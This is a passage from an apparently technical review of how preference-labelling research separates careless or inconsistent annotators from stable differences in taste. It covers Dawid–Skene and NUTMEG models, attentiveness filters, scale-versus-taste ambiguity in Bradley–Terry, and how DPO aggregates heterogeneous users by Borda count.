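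An annotator could find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one time and evasive the next, so a constructed preference is a reasonable guess. But the shares in the table don't show how often annotators lack a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so the table leaves out every identical answer that an annotator scored consistently. Without those consistent cases, we can't calculate a self-agreement rate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

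The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues used the type of content to help classify the cases. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, then treated this as evidence that their types are meaningful. Abercrombie and colleagues found that judgements of this kind can also vary widely between researchers.

Some of the PRISM scores may not be ratings. Kirk and colleagues found a spike at exactly 50, the score that the site recorded if a participant didn't move the slider. Ghafouri and colleagues print nine of their PRISM cases, and four of these include a score of 50, one of them for the reply to "Hello".

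Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a test of consistency over time, and their guidelines require such tests to use repeats in different sessions. But the PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so most of the repeats were probably close together. Some may even have been side by side, because participants saw two answers from the same model after their first message, and in a short exchange the two could be identical. The repeats are therefore better evidence of noise within a session than of whether preferences last.

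Requiring both answers to come from the same model also excluded 21 cases where the text was identical. Participants didn't know which model had written an answer, so these cases were equally good repeats.

### The same request in different words

PluriHarms has no identical prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether wording affects ratings. These are the results for the three pairs they judged equivalent:

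| Subject of the pair | Annotators | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| All three | 281 | | 16.7% |

Of the 281 pairs of scores, 70.8% differed by at most 15 points and 12.5% by 16 to 30. Ghafouri and colleagues call the remaining 16.7% strongly inconsistent and attribute them to constructed preferences. One annotator gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. On the four pairs of prompts where one was more harmful, 7.9% of annotators scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of non-attitudes.

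However, the "equivalent" prompts may differ in more than wording. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If both prompts in a pair came from the same original, the model wrote them to differ in harm. In the pair about the app, one prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' own criteria, a stated safety purpose makes a prompt less harmful, so an annotator could reasonably score these two differently.

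The two app prompts had almost the same average rating, so the individual gaps went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. The averages for the two reactor prompts were 15 points apart, which suggests that annotators tended to react to the change in the same way. They may have been responding to alarming words, or they may have agreed that one request was worse.

The test also lacks a baseline, because nobody rated exactly the same prompt twice. If an annotator's repeated scores for one prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 16% of pairs would differ by more than 30 points even if wording had no effect. A better design would repeat some prompts word for word and reword others, then compare the score gaps in the two groups. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded items, but it had only 15 participants, two of whom gave equivalent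 prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked what inconsistency does to the combined result. They used three language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same annotator's scores in a random set of equally many prompts

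A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it doesn't average out as symmetric noise would.

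PluriHarms also simulates labelling on a small budget by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether a prompt scored as harmful, with the threshold at 50. It reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but the details in its appendix imply a smaller effect. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The 13.2 points are likewise the gap between the halves. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by only about 6.6 points.

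A more basic problem is that the ratio doesn't measure within-rater inconsistency, because it compares scores for different prompts. Suppose one annotator scores a general question about privacy at 10 and a request for help with stalking at 90, while another scores both at 90. The first annotator's scores vary more within the theme, but that annotator may be better at telling the prompts apart and may give the same scores again tomorrow.

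The top of the scale also leaves strict annotators less room to vary. Dividing by each annotator's own variance corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale, but not for a ceiling that affects some themes more than others. Suppose a lenient annotator scores five prompts in a severe theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five in a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict annotator adds 30 points to every score but can't go above 100. If these are all the prompts, the ratios are:

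| Annotator | Severe theme | Mild theme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The strict annotator looks far more consistent in the severe theme, although both annotators would repeat their scores exactly. The mild theme partly offsets this, because the ceiling also reduces the strict annotator's overall variance. The net effect depends on how many prompts lie near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues don't test how much of the −0.65 correlation this effect explains.

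The ratio also varies more between themes than between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of its variance. They estimated that 51% of the remaining variance was between themes and 11% between annotators. The ratio is therefore a weak basis for removing annotators.

If lenient annotators hold a stable view, filtering them out removes that view and makes a disagreement look like consensus. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the ratings reflect differences between people. They had GPT-4.1 predict 50 of an annotator's ratings from that person's other 100. The average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when the model saw average ratings from everyone instead. If most ratings were arbitrary, a person's own ratings would have helped much less. However, the improvement may partly reflect how people use the scale,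 and because all the ratings came from one session, it may also reflect temporary states.

### Objections and an untested benefit

Ghafouri and colleagues expect some critics to say that existing noise models, such as those that estimate each annotator's reliability, can already handle inconsistency. They reply that a single noise distribution can't distinguish an answer that reflects no preference from one that would be informative if the wording stayed fixed. They also cite the lean towards leniency, but that evidence depends on the inconsistency ratio.

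Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of the gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. The remaining participants gave clearly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7, so they can't have been clicking at random throughout. But they could still have lost concentration at times during a task that typically took 65 minutes.

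To address concerns about cost, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would also provide a count of both consistent and inconsistent answers to identical items, which they couldn't get from PRISM.

They acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering or weighting labels this way would improve a reward model, because they didn't train one. A fair test would compare a model trained on all the labels with one trained on the filtered labels, and measure both against new labels from unfiltered annotators. If the test labels went through the same filter, the second model could score better just because the filter had removed people who disagreed with it.

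## Models that separate careless annotators from groups with different views

Most preference datasets have too few repeated labels to show how consistent an annotator is, but some record who gave each label. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used such records to estimate each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with other people's. If everyone is looking for the same answer, an annotator who often disagrees with the others is probably making mistakes. In preference data, that annotator may instead have different preferences.

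### One true label for everyone

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the model on which most later ones build. Every item has one true label that nobody observes, and every annotator has a confusion matrix, which is a table of how likely they are to give each label when a particular label is true. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the key assumption is that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. The likelihood of all the labels is then

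∏ᵢ Σₜ πₜ ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label for item i, πₜ is the share of items whose true label is t, and Cⱼ(t, k) is the chance that annotator j gives label k when the truth is t. Dawid and Skene fitted the model with expectation–maximization, the method that EM-DPO also uses. It repeats two steps:

1. For each item, estimate the probability of every possible true label, in proportion to πₜ ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ).
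2. Set Cⱼ(t, k) to the share of annotator j's labels that are k, weighting each item by the probability that its true label is t. Set πₜ to the average probability of t over all items.

For example, suppose three annotators who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time compare two responses. The 90% annotator picks response A and the other two pick B. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 4 to 1, even though most of the annotators picked B.

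It may seem odd that anyone can learn these accuracies without knowing the truth, but three annotators who label the same items are enough. If annotator j is right with probability aⱼ, whichever response is better, then for two annotators

2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

In the example, the good annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The three products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2a₁ − 1)², so a₁ is 0.9. The calculation fails if anyone labels at random, and it assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar result for full confusion matrices.

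The model works well when a right answer exists. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Ibrahim and colleagues report that it was wrong on 7.3% of items, compared with 10.3% for a majority vote. But with preferences, it can treat a consistent minority as careless. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer warm answers and 20% prefer brief ones, and the two groups want different responses on half the pairs. The model will take the majority's choice as the truth. Annotators in the minority will match that choice half the time, the same rate as someone choosing at random, even though they would repeat every label. If the groups disagreed on every pair, the minority would never match the majority, and the model would count each of their votes as evidence for the response they rejected.

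Huang, Zong and colleagues (*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, 2026) apply the Dawid–Skene model to preference labels, with "tie" as a third possible truth. They say that the true preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force one correct answer. Yet they score each annotator's reliability by how often the annotator's labels match it. The average score for the 227 annotators in MultiPref is 0.65, while random labelling would give 0.33. This could mean that annotators are often careless, their tastes differ, or both.

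The model also labels many more pairs as ties than a simple vote does, 29% instead of 12% in MultiPref. Huang and colleagues leave these pairs out of training because they consider them ambiguous, but this could also exclude pairs on which two groups firmly disagree. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treat each position in an example's list of labels as one annotator. The resulting scores, from 0.48 to 0.70, are therefore for six positions, each of which may contain labels from many people.

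### One true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to keep such minorities by giving each subpopulation of annotators its own true label. Their model extends MACE, a 2013 model in which an annotator either gives the true label or "spams". NUTMEG describes the labels of one item as follows:

1. Each group has a true label for the item, and all labels are equally likely in advance.
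2. Annotator j pays attention with probability θⱼ, their competence, and then always gives their own group's true label.
3. Otherwise the annotator draws a label from a personal distribution that ignores the item, for example by always choosing the first response.

"Spam" here covers every label that differs from the group's, honest or not. The developer has to assign each annotator to a group, for example by age or gender. Ivey and colleagues suggest that grouping annotators by clustering their behaviour could also work, but they didn't test this.

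The true labels of different groups are independent in this model, so the likelihood splits into one factor per group. Fitting NUTMEG is therefore equivalent to fitting MACE separately to each group, apart from an optional step that fills in a group's label on items that nobody from the group saw. The model treats a label that departs from the majority as a view if it matches other labels from the annotator's own group, and as spam otherwise. If the groups are men and women, a woman who consistently disagrees with most other women gets a low competence score, even if she would give the same answers next month.

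Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 annotators split 80–20 into a majority and a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. The share of items on which the groups had different true labels ranged from none to all, and the average spam rate ranged from 0 to 25%. As the groups disagreed more, older models became less accurate about the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its competence scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by about 4%.

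NUTMEG's estimate of how often the groups disagree was good in the middle of the range, but too high when they disagreed on almost nothing and too low when they disagreed on nearly everything. The overestimate is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether two groups differ at all.

Small groups also need many more labels. With 10% spam, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group with 30% of the annotators, but a group with 10% of them needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same level. This is partly because many items have no label from the smaller group. With five labels per item, about a third of items (0.8⁵) have no label from a 20% minority, and the model has to guess the group's view of those from other items. Recruiting more people from the small group would help more than collecting extra labels from everyone.

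The simulated annotators belong to known groups whose attentive members all agree, as NUTMEG assumes. To test the model on real annotators, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known age, gender, race and education rated how offensive or polite texts were. They reduced the five-point ratings to two labels, ran NUTMEG separately for each of the four traits, and trained classifiers to predict each group's labels. They compared the predictions with the labels of annotators left out of training.

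For politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched the new annotators better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues read the offensive examples and found most of them highly subjective. Some annotators, for instance, may object to any vulgar word, even in an encouraging message. Such annotators are consistent, but if their rule is unrelated to age, gender, race or education, NUTMEG will treat their labels as spam.

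The politeness result is good evidence that removing unusual labels helps a classifier predict what a group will say, but weaker evidence that the removed labels were careless. Some may have reflected a stable taste held by a few people in the group. Dropping those labels might also improve the classifier's score, because they add little to a prediction for the whole group.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a model with a similar problem, which finds groups of annotators without demographic information. If some annotators depart from the majority on the same items, their errors aren't independent, and an algorithm can cluster the annotators by how strongly their labels correlate. The model then gives each cluster a confusion matrix for its "collective confusion" about the one true label. NUTMEG would represent the same pattern as a group's own truth. The labels can show that some people depart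 from the majority together, but not whether they share a taste or a mistake, such as misreading the instructions in the same way.

### Splitting the variance of labels

Chew and colleagues' framework attributes variation to item difficulty, annotator tendencies and situational noise. Its fullest form adds a fourth source, the annotator's stable reading of a particular item, which corresponds to a difference in taste. Developers don't have to sort annotators into groups before using the framework.

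In Chew and colleagues' VariErr case study, whether items or annotators seemed to matter more depended on whether labels were compared with the consensus or with each annotator's later judgement of their own labels. The contrast sharpened when they added a measure of item ambiguity to the model. On ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. They conclude that annotators found their own decisions on these items coherent even when others disagreed. The ninefold increase is less impressive than it looks, because they derived the ambiguity measure from the annotation patterns, so ambiguous items were likely to have more departures from the consensus anyway.

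They then modelled whether one annotator accepted another's label, together with its explanation. On average, annotators accepted about 90%. The last column below gives each source's share of the variance on the model's underlying scale, using the standard value of π²/3, or 3.29, for what a logistic model leaves unexplained:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator judging the label | 1.16 | 21% |
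| The item | 0.94 | 17% |
| The combination of judge and labeller | 0.23 | 4% |
| The annotator who gave the label | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Everything else | 3.29 | 58% |

The judge has the largest effect, but a judge who accepts fewer labels may just be strict. Differences in how people read the items should show up mainly in the combination of judge and labeller, which Chew and colleagues call the hallmark of human label variation. Its share is only 4%. The four annotators form just 16 combinations, and in four of these, annotators judge their own labels. If people tend to accept their own work, that would produce some of the 4%. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

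The largest share of the variance is "everything else". A logistic model fixes this leftover variance instead of estimating it from the data, and measures the other parts against it. In this study, it contains both momentary noise and each annotator's stable reading of each item, because the model has no separate term for how an annotator reacts to a particular item. The first model in the case study includes a term for the labelling round, with a variance of 0.05, which Chew and colleagues interpret as situational noise. But if the term has one value per round, as it appears to, it measures how far everyone's error rate shifted between rounds, not how often an individual annotator was inconsistent.

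### Two settings that fit the same votes

Chatbot companies can also collect preferences from their users, who sometimes see two answers to their own question and click on the better one. Users know what they wanted, but nobody checks whether they read the answers. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), Cai and Li propose to identify careless users by always taking the two answers from different models, A and B, of which A is usually better. User j has an attentiveness ηⱼ between 0 and 1, and chooses model A's answer with probability

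½ + ηⱼ(μ − ½)

where μ is the rate at which attentive users choose A. A user with η = 0 picks at random, so their votes split evenly between the models.

Cai and Li point out that the votes alone can't determine both μ and a user's attentiveness. If μ is 0.6 and the user is fully attentive, the formula gives a 0.6 probability of a vote for A. If A's answer is always better (μ = 1) and the user's attentiveness is 0.2, it gives ½ + 0.2 × ½, which is also 0.6. The developer should keep the user's votes in the first case, but in the second most of them are random clicks. Collecting more votes from the same user makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise but doesn't show which case is true.

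To choose between the two settings, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as a rule that μ can't exceed 0.7. For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for every user. They suggest that a developer could estimate it from a few tens of expert labels. That is enough if model A is far better than B. But if μ is 0.6, an estimate from 50 labels has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it might not show which model is better.

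In an experiment with 400 simulated users, Cai and Li kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their votes with DPO. They compared how often the result beat the original model:

| Rate at which attentive users choose model A | All users | Users who seem attentive | Users who are attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

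The filter stops helping when the two models are equally good, because attentive and careless users then split their votes in the same way. The simulation used a single reward model to generate every attentive choice, so it doesn't show what happens when tastes differ. Suppose model A writes long answers and B writes short ones. A careful reader who wants a long answer half the time would choose A 50% of the time and look completely inattentive. Cai and Li suggest clustering users or accounting for their prompts when μ varies between people, but the developer then has to estimate μ for each cluster.

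Having users label the same item twice would distinguish the two settings if attentive users have firm preferences, as they do in the simulation. A user with attentiveness η then gives the same answer twice with probability (1 + η²)/2, which is 100% for the fully attentive user and 52% for the one with η = 0.2. Cai and Li rule this out for a live product because a company can't require its users to label anything twice, but it could try this with paid annotators or volunteers.

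### Noise as whatever the model fails to predict

In all these models, an annotator's estimated noise depends on what the model can predict. Dawid–Skene can predict that an annotator will follow the majority, and NUTMEG can predict that an annotator will follow their group. Both count stable behaviour that fits neither pattern as error.

Reward models that use features of the responses have the same weakness. Consider an annotator who always prefers the shorter answer to technical prompts and the longer answer to all others. If half the prompts are technical, this annotator chooses the longer answer half the time. A model with a single weight on length then fits best when that weight is zero, so it predicts every choice with p = 0.5, as it would for someone tossing a coin. Asking about the same pairs again would separate the two, because this annotator would repeat every answer and a coin-tosser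 would repeat only about half.

The error is harder to notice when the features explain some of the choices. If only 30% of the prompts are technical, the annotator chooses the longer answer 70% of the time. The model estimates a moderate preference for longer answers and attributes the other 30% of choices to noise. These estimates imply a self-agreement rate of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, when the real rate is still 100%.

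That difference measures how much the model has missed. Let p̂ be the model's prediction for an annotator and a pair, and suppose that p̂ is correct on average for all pairs with the same features. By the same algebra as the repeat identity,

self-agreement in repeats − self-agreement implied by the model = 2 × (average variance of p around p̂)

In the example, the gap is 100% − 58%, or 42 points. When p is 1 for 70% of pairs and 0 for the rest, its variance around 0.7 is 0.21, which is half the gap. If the real rate matches the model's, the remaining variation is noise. If the real rate is higher, the annotator has stable preferences that the model doesn't capture. As before, the repeats should come from different sessions.

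A developer can also reduce the problem with a richer model. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) starts from models that give each annotator one "rationality" parameter, which measures how closely their choices follow a shared reward. It calls this too restrictive because a person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. Some newer models let the parameter vary with the type of prompt, while others give each annotator their own reward, based on what the developer knows about them. A model can also learn an embedding for each annotator, a list of numbers that summarizes the tastes shown in their labels.

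If the model included an interaction between length and prompt type, it would predict the choices of the annotator in the example perfectly. But every extra parameter makes it easier to mistake random choices for a preference. The usual check is to test the model on labels that weren't used to fit it. Accurate predictions show that the annotator's choices follow a pattern, at least over the period the data cover. If the predictions are poor, the annotator could be noisy, the model could lack the right feature, or the annotator could have given too few labels.

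### A noisy annotator or a weaker preference

The Bradley–Terry model has another ambiguity, which remains even when the features are complete. With an annotator-specific noise level s, the probability of choosing the first response is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))/s)

An annotator's choices depend only on the reward gap divided by the noise level s. An annotator with a gap of 2 and a noise level of 1 chooses the first response 88% of the time, and so does one with a gap of 4 and a noise level of 2. Multiplying an annotator's rewards and noise level by the same number therefore has no observable effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the same is true when the noise level varies from prompt to prompt.

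Repeats can't resolve this, because both annotators also have the same self-agreement rate of 79%.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, deal with the ambiguity by requiring each person's reward weights to be positive and add up to 1. They can then estimate the weights and a separate "temperature", which plays the role of s. This is enough for their aim of finding out how a person trades one quality against another. But because everyone has the same total weight, someone who cares little about any of the qualities will appear to have a high temperature.

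The distinction doesn't affect which response a single annotator prefers, but it matters when a developer combines labels from several annotators. If one annotator chooses the first response 88% of the time and another chooses it 62% of the time, a model with a shared reward will rate the second as less reliable. But the second annotator may be just as careful and have a preference only a quarter as strong, in which case their labels are accurate and need no correction.

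The confusion has limits, because noise changes only the overall size of an annotator's weights. Suppose three annotators have these weights on brevity and warmth:

| Annotator | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 |

Ben may be noisier than Ana or may care half as much, and we can't tell which from the labels. Cara differs from both in taste, since no noise level can turn a ratio of 2 to 1 into 1 to 2. Similarly, noise can move p towards 50% but not past it, so this kind of noise alone can't produce a real preference for the opposite response.

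Economists and transport researchers, who use the same formula to study what people buy or how they travel, have argued for years about whether models can separate differences in noise, which they call scale, from differences in taste. Some claim that their models do. Hess and Rose, in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, accept that people differ in scale but call attempts to separate it from taste misguided. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, show that a standard model with freely correlated weights already allows for differences in scale, along with every other reason why a person's weights might rise and fall together.

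Noise can also depend on the pair of responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap times the annotator's attention, plus any default tendency, such as favoring the first response. A small gap with full attention and a large gap with little attention both produce votes near 50–50, and annotators contradict themselves about equally often in either case.

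If attention differs between pairs, a Bradley–Terry model can get the ranking wrong. In one of Xing's examples, response A is better than B, and B is better than C. The majority is right on every pair, but annotators easily notice that B beats C and barely notice that A beats C, so the fitted model ranks B first. A developer could test for hidden differences by giving some annotators more time or help checking facts. The votes should move away from 50–50 if the difference was hidden, and stay there if the responses are equally good. Response times may also help, since Xing found that in a perceptual task they carried information about the size of the gap that single labels didn't.

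### What identifiers buy and what repeats add

Models that score individual annotators need annotator identifiers to work as intended. When a dataset lacks them, the missing information can easily be mistaken for a lack of disagreement. *MixDPO* (2026) uses Anthropic's HH dataset as a "relatively preference homogeneous" control case, but specifies that this refers to observable variation. Since HH doesn't link labels to people, its annotators could differ a great deal without anyone being able to tell.

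Identifiers let a developer look for stable preferences in two ways. Other annotators may depart from the majority on the same pairs, or an annotator's choices may follow features of the prompts and responses. The table shows four annotators who each agree with the majority on half the pairs, so a Dawid–Skene model would consider all of them useless:

| Annotator | Agreement with the most similar annotators | Choices predictable from length and prompt type | Self-agreement |
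|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Belongs to a group with its own taste | 100% | Depends on the taste | 100% |
| Wants short technical answers and long others, unlike anyone else | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a stable taste that nobody shares and no recorded feature explains | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With enough labels, annotator identifiers are enough to tell the second and third annotators from the coin-tosser. Telling the fourth from the coin-tosser requires having the same annotator label the same items again, which works without any assumption about what the annotator's taste depends on.

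A few repeats per person can settle clear cases like these. An annotator who answers by coin toss has about a one in a thousand chance of matching all of ten earlier answers. Finer comparisons between people need many more repeats. If an annotator's true self-agreement rate is 75%, the standard error of the estimate is about 14 percentage points with ten repeats and 19 with five. But pooling 200 annotators who each repeat five pairs reduces the standard error to roughly 1.4 points, which is precise enough to check whether a model has the right amount of noise overall.

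This makes individual scores a risky basis for weighting. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining an annotator's consistency over time, across wordings and across response orders into one reliability score, and multiplying that annotator's training loss by it. One version uses the lowest of the separate scores, so a single unlucky result could remove most of an annotator's influence. Even accurate scores would give less weight to people who are often close to indifferent, so a group with weaker preferences than another would lose influence.

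Modellers can also limit how much disagreement a noise parameter can explain. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which ranks answers to questions about mental healthcare, uses a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a slope for each expert annotator. It bounds both, because the model could otherwise account for contradictory ratings by pushing one expert's parameter to an extreme. The bounds rest on a judgement about how unreliable an expert could plausibly be, and repeat ratings from the same experts would provide evidence for that judgement.

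Annotator identifiers already reveal many stable patterns, so a developer can save most repeat labels for annotators whose choices the model can't explain. If 20 of 200 annotators have very low reliability scores, asking each to label ten earlier pairs again takes 200 labels. Those who match nearly all their earlier answers have tastes that the model is missing, and the developer can read their choices or ask them for reasons. For those who match about half, the developer still has to find out whether they were careless or had no preference, for example by repeating some pairs with a tie option.

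## Training one model on users who want different things

A developer who knows that annotators firmly disagree may still have to train a single model for all of them. The developer may not know which kind of user is asking, or may want everyone to get the same answer on questions of fact and safety. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides users into types, each with its own reward for every response, and defines the goal for a single model as the highest average reward across users. Ordinary DPO can fail to reach that goal even with unlimited labels.

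### When the vote and the average reward differ

Suppose 70% of users favour response A with a reward gap of 1, the other 30% favour B with a gap of 3, and everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule:

| Users | Share | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of choosing A (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 1 | 0.731 |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 0.047 |
| Average | | −0.2 | 0.526 |

A gets about 53% of the votes, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels scores A higher than B by log(0.526/0.474), or 0.10, even though the average reward is 0.2 higher for B.

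The two differ because the logistic curve flattens out. A gap of 1 moves a user's p 23 points away from 50%, and a gap of 3 moves it 45 points, so a preference three times as strong has only about twice the effect on the vote. If the minority's gap were 30 instead of 3, A would still get 51% of the votes, but the average reward would favour B by 8.3. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the loss to the population has no upper limit.

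They also work out whose preferences ordinary training favours. If rewards are linear and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, training recovers a weighted average of users' tastes. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, which measures how much their choices vary. On the pair in the table, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for the majority and 0.045 for the minority. Users who choose inconsistently because their preferences are mild therefore get more weight than users with strong preferences. Someone who tosses a coin on every pair doesn't affect the direction of the result, because they have no preference to contribute to the average.

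### From Bradley–Terry to Borda count

A mixture of Bradley–Terry users needn't behave like one Bradley–Terry user, as the earlier example of short, medium and long answers showed. Shirali and colleagues prove this with cycles. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, three separate votes in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, because each response wins once either way and the rewards enter both products identically. In the earlier example, the two cycles have probabilities of 12.3% and 7.1%, so no single Bradley–Terry model can match both, and training can only produce a compromise.

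*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that reward training compromises between users by ranking responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, where the ranking appears in how much training raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the original model.

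When the training loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every response its own reward.

With two responses, the Borda winner is whichever gets more votes. With more, Borda count can favour a response that few people like best. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths:

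| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first. It beats each of the others in only 50.3% of votes.

Borda count also depends on which responses the developer collected. In another example, one type of user has rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for responses A, B and C, and an equally common type has rewards of 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward. DPO ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%. More labels don't help, because DPO produces these rankings even with unlimited data.

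To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, treating the answer options as responses and party groups as types. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. On most questions, though, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking. The analysis has the same weakness as the simulated polls used to test EM-DPO, because it treats all members of a group, such as Republicans, as identical people choosing with some randomness.

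### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, the date, the instructions and random error, so the theorem applies even without disagreement between people. Training combines all of these contexts by Borda count, so it treats a conflict between two people the same way as a conflict between one person's labels on two days.

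The source of the conflict affects how much harm this does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent variation with the same well-behaved distribution to every response, the learned ranking still matches average utility. Momentary noise may often meet this condition. Differences in taste usually don't, because they affect some responses much more than others. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from mostly high-income customers. Most of them prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This seriously harms students who need the money and saves the majority only a small inconvenience.

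To detect such cases, they propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. In one version the range is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. This is Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero.

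They tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which annotators labelled some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The share of the variation in utility explained by the responses themselves (r²) was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the mixture of criteria without information about which criterion annotators had used for each pair.

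They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of them. A distributional model that scored each response at the 1st percentile, near the bottom of its range, did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. When the same distributional model scored responses by their average, the rate was 32.1%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

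The method learns from single anonymous labels, so its ranges don't measure disagreement between people, and Worlds A and B would lead to the same model.

### What anonymous labels leave out

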